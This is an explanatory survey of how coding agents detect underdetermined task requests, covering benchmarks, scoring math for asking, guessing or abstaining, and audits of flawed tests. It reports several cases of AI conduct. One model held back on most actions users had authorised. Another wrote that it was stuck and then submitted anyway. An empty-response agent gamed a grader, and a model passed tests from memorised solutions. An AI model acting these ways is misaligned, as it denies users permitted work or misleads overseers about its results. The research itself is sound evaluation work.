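# Detecting underdetermined specifications in software agent tasks

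## What a request must settle before an agent can act correctly

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, run commands and edit code. People give it a task in ordinary language, usually a bug report or feature request, and it works step by step until it submits a change or stops. These requests often leave out details. Many of the gaps are harmless because the agent can look up the answer or any sensible choice would do. Other gaps would lead two competent programmers to build different things, and only the requester could say which is right. Researchers who study underdetermined specifications ask how an agent can detect gaps of this second kind before it edits any code, and what it should do next.

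### How a coding agent works on a task

The agent starts from a repository, which holds a project's source code, tests, documentation and change history. Its task usually comes as an issue, a short written report of something that users or developers want changed. The agent returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or alter. The harness is the software that connects the model to the repository and gives it tools, files and instructions. The model proposes an action, such as searching for the word "export", and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and harness together. For instance, an agent can ask a person a question only if its harness includes a way to do so.

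Most experiments on this subject build on one benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, each made by taking an issue that programmers had already fixed and restoring the repository to its state before the fix. The agent sees the issue and the old code, and its patch counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that existing behaviour still works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after 93 developers had screened 1,699 of the originals for vague issues and unfair tests (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

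OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests it re-examined reject correct patches, and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Researchers still use the set to study incomplete requests because reviewers judged its issues complete, so details can be removed from them deliberately.

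No person takes part in a SWE-bench run, so experiments on asking questions normally use a simulated user, a second language model that holds the full requirements, to answer them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the complete issue and told it to answer only from that text, or to reply that it did not have the information. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) allows less conversation. Its simulated user compares each question with a list of the gaps that annotators planted in the task, and returns either the prepared answer or "irrelevant question".

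In doing so it also acts as a judge, a language model that labels or grades text in place of a human reader. Judges are flexible and cheaper than people, but their labels have to be checked against human ones. When Trinh and colleagues did this, they measured 97% precision and 91% recall. A simulated user answers at once and never loses patience, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that theirs may be more cooperative than a real one.

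### When a specification is underdetermined

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, described a specification as a requirement that gives an implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. Few issues meet that standard. But a coding agent can also search the repository, so a fair definition has to account for whatever it could find there. A specification is therefore underdetermined when the request and everything the agent can inspect leave two or more materially different results equally justified.

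Suppose a company produces a weekly file of customer accounts and an employee files the issue "remove inactive accounts from the export". The issue doesn't specify what to name the variable that holds the filtered list, but this gap is harmless because nobody cares about the name. It also doesn't specify whether the file should be CSV or JSON. The employee would certainly care about that, but the gap is recoverable because the existing export code already writes one of them. Finally, the issue doesn't specify how many days without activity make an account inactive. Cut-offs of 30 and 180 days both give code that runs cleanly, but the two files could differ by thousands of customers. If nothing in the repository favours either figure, the gap is blocking, because it changes what counts as correct and only a person can fill it.

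The agent could fall back on common practice for some details. Trinh and colleagues do not count a gap as blocking if an experienced developer would guess the answer, and they give three retries and port 8080 as examples. "Inactive" has no such default. The security control of the US standards body NIST, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, leaves the period blank for each organisation to fill in. The Controls Assessment Specification's *5.3* sets 45 days but also takes the organisation's own policy as an input, and Tarleton State University's *AC-2(3): Access Control* sets 180 days. All of these rules concern disabling accounts for security rather than tidying a file, so an agent that borrowed one of them would still be guessing.

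Whether a request is underdetermined has little to do with how difficult the task is. Making the export produce an identical file in a tenth of the time might take a week, yet any two engineers would agree on whether the agent had done it. Dropping the inactive accounts may take one line, but engineers could disagree about which accounts should go. A stronger model is more likely to manage the faster export, but it has no more information about which accounts to drop. Experimenters therefore try to hold difficulty constant. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept only the SWE-bench Pro tasks that each of their three reference models had solved at least once in three attempts with the full description.

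A real example comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where a user reported that one function accepts a `copy` argument and then ignores it. Someone reading only that report could make the function obey the argument, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers instead retired the argument, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion that, as OpenAI notes, the agent cannot see.

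Researchers disagree about how to establish that a gap is blocking. One approach relies on expert judgement. Ambig-SWE uses the criterion that an expert could not produce a successful solution without the missing information, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) ask what a correct patch would need if the agent were to make no assumption it could not verify. Pu and colleagues begin with estimates of this kind. A language model scores each piece of a request at 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and for guessability (could the agent infer it?), and ranks the pieces by

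priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the accounts example, the variable name scores zero because it is not critical, the file format scores zero because the agent can infer it, and the number of days scores one.

They then remove the piece and run agents on the request. They call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the end results vary, and benign if all attempts succeed with the same result. Test runs are harder to dispute than an opinion, but their results depend on the agents as well as the request. The benign category includes both recoverable gaps and harmless ones. It would also include a request that left the number of days open, if every model happened to assume 90 and the answer key also used 90. Pu and colleagues also had to set aside requests that still seemed complete after the removal. For example, cutting the age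 range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for something else, and even a careful agent could not tell that the author wanted a specific age group.

### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

Trinh and colleagues sort blocking gaps into three types, and the accounts issue can have any of them. Information is *missing* when a required value appears nowhere, as with the number of days. One of their tasks, for example, omits the fallback value that a parser should return on failure. A request is *ambiguous* when its wording supports several implementations. "Inactive" might mean that the customer has not logged in, has not bought anything, or has a status field set to "closed", and even with a precise number of days, the agent would not know which event to count from. Information is *contradictory* when two instructions cannot both be followed.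 For example, the issue might call for removing inactive accounts while the export's documentation says that auditors will receive a complete list. The agent then has plenty of information but no rule for deciding which instruction to follow.

The types are much older than coding agents. In a paper on the "seven sins of the specifier", Meyer (1985) listed silence (a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers), ambiguity and contradiction, with nearly the same definitions. His running example was a short problem statement by the computer scientist Peter Naur about breaking text into lines of limited length. As Meyer (2018) recounts in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, the statement omits the case of a single word longer than the line, and two critics who tried to repair it used four times as many words and introduced new faults. Requirements engineering, the study of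 what a system should do rather than how it should do it, developed around such problems. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) surveyed 228 organisations and found that incomplete or hidden requirements were among the most cited problems and among those most often tied to project failure. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes the prompt an agent receives as functioning as a software requirement.

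Gaps also differ in what they are about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the goal of a task, the context needed to carry it out and the constraints on how the agent may do so. Constraints deserve particular attention because an agent can finish the job and still break a rule that nobody wrote down. For example, the company may have to keep reporting accounts that are under a legal hold, even though nothing in the issue or the export code hints at it. An undefined word is easier to catch because it appears in the text, where the agent can question it.

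A related case is a request that rests on a false premise. For example, somebody may have filtered out the inactive accounts last week and forgotten to close the ticket. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, constructed this situation by applying the correct fix to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in advance and then giving the agent the original complaint. Such a request is not strictly underdetermined. The only justified result is to leave the code alone, and the agent can establish that by trying to reproduce the fault. It belongs with the other cases because an agent that treats every issue as an order to edit will go wrong in the same way.

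The verdict on the accounts issue therefore depends on what the repository contains, and the agent will not know that until it has looked.

| What the agent finds | Verdict on "inactive" | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No definition anywhere | Blocking gap (missing) | Ask for the period and the kind of activity |
| One setting of 90 days, which the login page and reminder emails both use | Recoverable gap | Use the setting and mention it |
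| 30 days in the mailing code, 180 in the security code | Blocking gap (ambiguous) | Ask which of the two applies |
| A filter that already drops these accounts | False premise | Change nothing and report why |

The second row is less certain than it looks. A definition written for reminder emails is good evidence of what the company means by the word, but weaker evidence if the setting is years old and no running code refers to it. Deciding that a gap is recoverable requires finding information and judging whether it is relevant.

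### Four responses and three skills

An agent that suspects a gap in a request can investigate further, ask, proceed on a stated assumption, or abstain. Investigation comes first because it requires nothing from the user. In Ambig-SWE, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code and then ask only about what they could not find there, whereas DeepSeek's and Qwen's models asked at once, including about details they could have found in the code.

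Pu and colleagues note that asking a question interrupts the person, delays the work, and reduces trust when questions become excessive; an ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. For the export, that depends on who receives the file. If a colleague will glance at it on Monday, the agent could reasonably choose 90 days, put the number in one clearly named setting and tell the employee what it assumed. If the file goes straight to a regulator, a wrong guess would do far more harm than stopping to ask.

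Studies differ on whether stating an assumption counts as good behaviour. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that write research reports, puts stated assumptions in their own category, between asking the user and showing no sign of noticing that the request is underspecified. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarification by coding agents, lists "I will assume the data is sorted" among its failures, as an invented constraint that bypasses the user. A silent guess is worse on either view, because the user has to find it before correcting it. *ClarEval* gives the example of an agent that is told to "clean up" a table and simply deletes every row with a missing value.

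To abstain is to explicitly withhold a change and give the reason. Gloaguen and colleagues measure abstention less strictly, counting any patch that leaves the working code unchanged, whether or not the agent gave a reason. Abstention is appropriate for the stale ticket, and for a blocking gap when nobody is available to answer and a wrong change would do damage.

To ask well, an agent must notice that something is missing, choose a question that will obtain it, and use the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues test these three abilities separately. An agent can have one without the next. For example, Trinh and colleagues observed Claude Opus 4.6 write in its reasoning that it was stuck on a database task and then submit an answer anyway.

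Choosing a good question is hard. "Can you provide more details?" is unlikely to get a useful answer, and most users could not answer a question about the internal state of a cache. A question can also contain an untested assumption. If an agent asked, "After how many days without a login should an account drop out?", the employee would give a number, but the agent still would not know whether logins are what matter. Agents can also fail to use the answer. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it went back to searching the repository until it had found the same files itself.

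## Why common scoring rewards guessing

An agent that has noticed a blocking gap can guess, ask or abstain. On most coding benchmarks, a guess can never score lower than a refusal, so an agent tuned to do well on them has no reason to say that a request is unclear.

### Guessing or abstaining

Take the request to remove inactive accounts from the export. Suppose the agent has searched the repository, found no definition of "inactive", and settled on 90 days as its best guess. Let *p* be the chance that this guess matches what the employee meant. A correct result earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining earns *a* points. Assume for now that the agent makes no mistakes in the code itself. On average a guess then earns

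*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is more than *a* when

*p* > (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*).

SWE-bench gives one point for a patch that passes the hidden tests and nothing for any other outcome, so *a* and *L* are both zero. The threshold is therefore zero, and a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a clear explanation of why nobody could settle the request from the repository. If a wrong result loses one point (*L* = 1), the agent should guess only when *p* is above 0.5. If it loses three points, the threshold is 0.75. Credit for abstaining also raises the threshold. If abstaining gets 0.3 points and a wrong result loses none, the agent should guess only when *p* is above 0.3.

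Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that when a grader awards only 0 or 1, and always 0 for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench. They point out that on every such benchmark, a model that guesses when unsure would outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure.

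The paper's remedy is to write a confidence target *t* into the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0. Substituting this penalty for *L* above, with *a* = 0, gives a threshold of exactly *t*, so the formula is right. It gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, but that is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.

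The proof fits factual questions better than underdetermined requests. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as misunderstanding a user who asks about phones but means land lines. What the employee means by "inactive" is also context outside the prompt. The arithmetic still applies if the hidden tests faithfully represent the user's intent, because *p* here is the chance of matching that intent. Kalai and colleagues also point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess. An agent that searches the whole repository and finds nothing should still guess under binary grading.

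A penalty changes how confident an agent should be before it guesses, but it does not make the agent's confidence accurate. Suppose an agent estimates *p* at 0.95 when the true value is 0.5. With *L* = 3, it will guess, expecting to gain 0.8 points, but will lose one point on average. In these terms, detecting an underdetermined specification means estimating *p* well, and better scoring only gives the agent an incentive to try.

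### Adding the option to ask

For an agent that asks a question, let *s* be the chance that it codes the change correctly once it knows the intent, *q* the chance that it gets a useful answer, and *c* the penalty for asking. Without a useful answer, the agent acts on its guess.

A guess now succeeds only if the agent has both read the intent correctly and written correct code, so it earns *ps*(1 + *L*) − *L* on average. With a useful answer the agent earns *s*(1 + *L*) − *L* instead. The difference between the two is *s*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*), and the agent collects it with probability *q*. Asking therefore beats guessing when

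*q* · *s* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + *L*) > *c*.

Asking a question is more valuable when the guess is likely to be wrong, the answer is likely to lead to working code, and a right result is worth much more than a wrong one. The following three cases use *q* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1.

| Chance the guess is right (*p*) | Cost of a wrong result (*L*) | Expected gain from asking | Better choice at a cost of 0.1 |
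|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.036 | Guess |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.144 | Ask |

The agent is equally confident in the last two rows, but it should guess in one and ask in the other. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% confident" would treat both the same. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general calculation, in which the agent estimates how much each possible question would improve the expected result, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the user the best question only if its net value is positive.

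The gain from asking a question has to be a better result. Many systems choose questions by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the user, but Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that such a question may have no bearing on the task. For example, an agent could be completely unsure what the employee would like to call a variable, and the answer would remove that uncertainty without improving the export.

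The inequality compares asking only with guessing, but when the penalty for errors is high, the agent should also consider abstaining. At *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 3, guessing loses an average of 1.2 points and abstaining scores zero. Asking, then abstaining if no useful answer arrives, earns an average of 0.38. At *L* = 9 asking would not help, because an agent that codes correctly nine times in ten only breaks even, even when it knows exactly what to build. It should abstain without asking, or hand the work to someone more reliable.

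The same inequality shows that a pass rate is a poor guide to when an agent should ask questions. Depending on the setup, it rewards either never asking or asking constantly, and neither would suit a person with work to do. In an ordinary SWE-bench run, nobody is there to reply, so *q* is zero and asking can never improve the agent's expected score. If an experimenter adds a simulated user but still scores only the final patch, *c* falls almost to zero and the agent should ask about everything it can think of.

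### Compliance bias

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "compliance bias" to mean an agent's incentive to proceed even when it lacks the information, evidence or permission to do so. They consider agents that change records, pay bonuses and restart servers as well as agents that write code. They argue that task-completion benchmarks build in this bias, because an agent that stops to ask uses up turns and risks not finishing, while one that guesses may get full credit.

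Several of their examples come from well-known benchmarks. In the database environment, one of eight in AgentBench, the grader compares a hash of the final table with a hash of the correct one, so an agent that guesses a missing record number and hits the right row scores the same as one that checked the number first. WebArena, which sets tasks on working copies of websites, limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses some of them to verify its next action may run out and score nothing, even if its caution was justified. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, grades only the final answer, so it neither rewards nor penalises checking along the way.

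Scoring can also ignore how much harm an error does. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues, who run a leaderboard for agents, that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. This scoring in effect sets *L* to zero for the leak, when its real value is enormous.

They also cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues about τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A trivial agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o, because the grader accepts a matching end state however the agent reached it. This is a different fault from rewarding guesses, and it presumably arises on tasks where the correct outcome leaves the data unchanged. It shows that grading only the end state can reward inaction as readily as lucky guessing.

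Scoring outside benchmarks also rewards guessing. People who rate model outputs during training tend to prefer confident, complete responses, and the model learns to produce them. Companies then track completion rates and the number of turns per task, and an agent that asks more questions looks worse on both measures, whether or not the questions were warranted. A question causes an immediate, visible delay, while the damage from a wrong assumption comes later, and people often blame it on something else, especially since the agent usually leaves no record of the assumption.

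The claim about benchmarks is sound because it follows from the scoring rules, but it is harder to show that those rules cause current agents' behaviour. None of the examples compares an agent before and after a change in scoring. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own test, Claude Opus 4.6 held back on about seven in ten actions that the user had already authorised. They count this as a second form of compliance bias, which stretches the term, because an incentive to proceed cannot explain an agent's refusal to act. Something else, perhaps training against harmful requests, must be making such models hold back.

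### When acting first is better

This does not mean that agents should ask by default. A patch normally sits on its own branch until someone merges it, and discarding it takes seconds. A person who cannot say in advance what "inactive" should mean may know as soon as they see the wrong customers disappear. Each question also interrupts someone, possibly over a detail they would have happily left to the agent.

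Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system accounts for possible later corrections when deciding whether to ask the user a question. It keeps several hypotheses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a finished result, and asks only if the benefit of asking outweighs the drawbacks. On ambiguous factual questions where the user could correct the first answer, it often predicted that a question would add nothing. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the users' preferences, about six percentage points more than a policy of always asking. Both tests used language models as the users, and neither involved code.

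They also observe that earlier work on clarification generally assumes the conversation ends when the assistant acts. Coding benchmarks are built on the same assumption, since they grade a single patch once. For a developer who reviews every draft and sends it back with comments, such a benchmark overstates the harm of a wrong first guess.

This simplified calculation assumes that questions always get useful answers and that the agent's code always does what the agent intends. Asking always takes effort *c*. Acting first takes extra effort only when the guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If the user then notices and spends effort *k* on a correction, the average is (1 − *p*)*k*. Acting first therefore takes less effort on average than asking if a correction takes less effort than two questions when *p* = 0.5, or twenty questions when *p* = 0.95.

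This all depends on the user noticing mistakes, because an unnoticed mistake incurs the full loss of 1 + *L*. With *p* = 0.95, *L* = 3, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2, the average loss from acting is 0.029 if the user catches nine mistakes in ten, well below the loss of 0.1 from asking. If the user catches only half, the average loss from acting rises to 0.105, and asking is slightly better.

A draft is a good way to find out what an employee wants when a wrong guess would be visible in the result. An employee who opens an exported file will see that the columns are in the wrong order, but the file will look normal if the agent defined "inactive" as 90 days without a login and the employee meant 180. The agent can make this kind of error easier to catch by stating its assumption next to the draft, such as "I treated 90 days without a login as inactive," so that the employee can correct it with a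 short reply.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build new software for a client from incomplete requirements, both models completed more tasks when they asked all their questions before coding than when they alternated between questions and code. For one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first and seven only when they continued during the work. For the other, the figures were 29 and three. The paper suggests that each new answer may have disrupted what the agent had already understood and decided. The result is relevant to the related idea that an agent will ask better questions once it has started coding, but the comparison did not test what a client notices in a working draft.

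A person's attention is also scarcer at some moments than at others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers one person who oversees several agents. In its example, an agent building a daily sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another, working on a checkout page, needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped until the same person answers. The paper's mathematical model has separate penalties for the notification, the time spent answering and the delay to each task.

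Each agent in the model can also keep searching for the answer, with diminishing prospects. Suppose the chance that the answer is in the records is *r*, and that one search finds it with chance *h* if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*rh*(1 − *h*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *h*)^*k*).

If *r* and *h* are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Each failed search is evidence that the gap is blocking, and at some point asking a question becomes a more efficient way to close it than searching again.

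Two of their results complicate any simple rule. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the reply can arrive while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Which question the person should take up first also depends on everything else in the queue, so no policy that looks at each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows its own chances of finding the answer, and real agents have neither advantage. But it does show that *c* is not a constant, because it is higher for the same question when other agents are waiting.

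The case for acting first holds when the change is easy to undo, the user will look at the result and could spot the mistake, and correcting it takes little more effort than answering a question would have. It fails for code that somebody will run before anybody reads it closely. Once a script has deleted inactive accounts, for example, reverting the script does not restore them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that long tasks make the problem worse, because if an agent makes an unchecked assumption at its second step, every later step builds on it and adds to what must be corrected.

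### Measuring whether an agent detects gaps

A pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's result passes the tests. Researchers often give an agent three attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@3. Neither measure distinguishes an agent that knew what to build from one that made a lucky guess, or an agent that abstained from one that failed. To measure detection, researchers have to know which requests contain a blocking gap and compare that with what the agent reported.

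| | Agent reports a gap | Agent reports no gap |
|---|---|---|
| The request has a blocking gap | True positive | False negative, usually a silent guess |
| The request has no blocking gap | False positive, such as over-asking | True negative |

Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are right, or true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real gaps that the agent reports, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Each is easy to maximise alone. An agent that reports a gap in every request has perfect recall, because recall ignores how many people it bothered needlessly. An agent that correctly reports only the most obvious gap has perfect precision, because precision ignores the gaps it missed.

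**Ask-F1.** Trinh and colleagues combine the two for tasks that contain several gaps. They calculate precision over questions, as the share that were relevant to some gap, and recall over gaps, as the share that a relevant question resolved. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the harmonic mean is much closer to the lower figure, at 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with only five questions, its harmonic mean would have been 80%.

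Ask-F1 measures an agent's questions but not their effect on its work. A gap counts as resolved once the simulated user returns the prepared answer, even if the agent then ignores it, and the score is the same whether the agent asked before or after it wrote the code. In the main comparison of four models by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks and the highest pass rate. The formula also has no term like *L*, so a gap that could corrupt a customer database counts as much as one that would spoil a warning message.

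The rules for judging questions also affect the score. The simulated user matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent that covers three gaps in a single message gets credit for one, although a busy person might well prefer that message to three interruptions. The simulated user also rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague might have answered. But the formula as written counts a second question about a resolved gap as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating itself. Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so Ask-F1 does not measure how an agent behaves when nothing is missing, and recall would be undefined for such a task because its denominator would be zero.

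*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. One version is complete and consistent, and the agent should carry it out. The other has one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means the agent should not act. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right.

An agent that always acts is right on every complete version and wrong on every altered one, so it never gets a whole pair right and scores zero. An agent that always abstains makes the opposite mistakes and also scores zero. A plain average over all the tasks would give each agent 50%. An agent that acts at random with probability *x*, regardless of the task, gets a pair right with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than 25%. To score higher, an agent has to respond to the difference between the two versions.

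The single figure hides what kind of mistake an agent makes. The two leading models in this benchmark are practically tied, though one is better at acting and the other at abstaining. Liu and colleagues therefore report accuracy on each version separately, along with a conditioned abstention rate, which is accuracy on the altered versions, counting only tasks whose complete version the agent handled correctly. This rate separates an agent's ability to abstain from its general competence. None of these figures measures how efficiently the agent worked, since on tasks that call for changes the test is only whether it took the required actions.

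Liu and colleagues count a refusal or a request for clarification as abstaining, but they fail an agent that stops silently. Gloaguen and colleagues use a looser rule that would pass the same agent, so scores from the two are not comparable.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian prefer to report three rates, so that one kind of error does not hide another. The safety rate is the share of hazardous requests on which the agent holds back, the usability rate is the share of properly authorised requests that it completes without needless friction, and the informed refusal rate is the share of correct refusals that name what is missing. However, the formula for the informed refusal rate requires only that the agent gives some reason, so a wrong reason would also count.

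Test sets usually contain a much higher or lower share of incomplete requests than an agent would meet at work, which greatly affects precision. For example, an agent might correctly judge 80% of complete requests and 80% of incomplete ones. If 50 of 100 requests have a blocking gap, it raises 40 justified alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 80%. If only 10 have a gap, it raises 8 justified alarms and 18 false ones, and precision drops to 31%. Its paired accuracy is the same in both cases. Whether people would find the agent helpful or exasperating depends on how often real requests leave out something that matters.

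## How often real software tasks leave out needed information

Most of the evidence comes from public issue trackers, where programmers wrote requests for one another rather than for an agent. Researchers have checked thousands of these issues, by hand and with language models, for whether a reader could have known what to build. Their estimates of the share that are defective range from about a sixth to more than a third, but not all of them counted the same defect.

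### The developers' verdict on SWE-bench

To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three developers score each of 1,699 issues from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant the issue made clear what a successful solution required, while 2 or 3 meant it was too vague to use. The developers used a similar scale to score whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. They marked 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the tests as potentially unfair. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for one of these reasons or another serious fault.

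One task that passed was a bug report for SymPy, a mathematics library. The user had pasted in a short call that crashed, and the hidden test made the same call and checked the result.

OpenAI used the harshest of the three developers' scores, so one objection was enough to flag an issue. The average developer must therefore have objected to between 12.8% of the issues (if no two developers ever objected to the same one) and 38.3% (if all three always agreed). OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. The developers had time to study each project but were not necessarily experts in it, and a maintainer might have understood some of the issues that confused them.

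Many of the discarded tasks seem to have been impossible rather than hard. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would not have happened if OpenAI had only removed the hardest ones. But the comparison does not separate the effect of vague issues from that of unfair tests, because OpenAI removed tasks with either problem at the same time.

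### Tests that require unstated behaviour

The screening missed many faulty tasks. In 2026 OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.

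In one example, a user of the code checker Pylint wanted its diagram tool to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the official fix introduced. The issue doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem without using it fails with an import error. In another example, the maintainers of SymPy fixed three faults in one function with a single patch. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

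Leaving out the name of the Pylint function matters only because of the test. In ordinary work it would be harmless, because the user only wants correct diagrams. Failing to describe the two SymPy faults is a real omission, because the maintainers wanted them fixed. Counting unfair tests therefore does not measure how many gaps are blocking.

In both cases an agent could do excellent work and still fail. If there were twenty equally natural names for the Pylint function, an agent that chose one at random would pass one time in twenty. An agent can also pass by remembering the answer. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around that version. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and anyone looking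 only at the scores would have credited it with understanding what the users wanted.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. This is still well above the 5 to 10% error rate given in *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to how it runs the benchmark.

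OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The agents could explore each repository, which helped them distinguish recoverable gaps, which nearby code would settle, from blocking gaps, which it would not.

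The total also includes overly lenient tests and misleading descriptions, so it overstates how often information was missing. OpenAI called tests that require more than the request states "wide tests" in the first audit and "underspecified prompts" in the second. Whether the test or the request is at fault depends on what the maintainers wanted.

Discarding tasks that lack needed information makes a benchmark a fairer test of programming, but the benchmark then can't test whether agents notice such gaps. If every request is complete, an agent is not penalized for never questioning one. Restoring the discarded tasks would not help unless researchers also labelled the gaps and gave agents credit for reporting them. OpenAI published the scores developers gave the tasks it rejected, and other researchers have used them to study what information the issues lacked.

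### What the issues left out

In their 2026 study of clarifying questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 112 issues that had scored 2 or 3 and read the developers' written reasons. Two of the researchers coded the first 30 separately, compared their results and then worked through the rest. They identified six categories and needed no new ones for a further 50 issues.

| What was missing | Share of the 112 issues | Example |
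|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% or 33% | The trace showing where the code crashes |
| Expected behaviour | 33% or 65% | The value a function should return |
| Implementation details | 37% | Whether to change existing logic or start afresh |
| External references | 15% | Documentation behind a link that nobody can open |
| Reproduction steps | 12% | The command that triggers the bug |
| Version or environment | 3% | The version of a library that shows the bug |

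The shares add up to 165% because many issues lacked more than one kind of information. The top two rows have alternative figures because the paper's table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, while its text reverses them.

The difference matters for detection because an agent can often recover a missing error message by running the code, but may have to ask what the code should do instead if nobody has said. The paper also concludes that the most common omissions are not the ones most closely tied to failure, though this conclusion depends largely on whether the figures in the text are the right ones.

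The categories come from the developers' explanations, so they describe what a reader found missing from the issue, but not how much of that information an agent could have gotten from the repository.

### Requirements reconstructed from the finished work

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, looked for omissions in ordinary issues that nobody had singled out as vague. They first interviewed ten experienced engineers from large technology companies about what the engineers needed to know before writing code, what they usually had to find out, and which omissions most often led to a wrong implementation. They used the answers to define six categories of information: the purpose and scope of the change, business rules, technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, and the meaning of data structures.

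They then gathered more than 2,000 issues, each with the code change that resolved it, and reduced them to 163 tasks with working environments and stable tests. For each task, agents running on GPT-5.4 read the issue, the repository and the finished change, then wrote questions and answers about whatever an implementer needed to know that the issue left implicit. Two of the researchers reviewed every question and answer. The average issue was about 300 words long but left 4.53 such points unstated.

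One issue, for example, is a report that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, strips spaces from the ends of values when it imports tab-separated files, even with trimming switched off. The report omits the requirement that the fix not affect comma-separated files.

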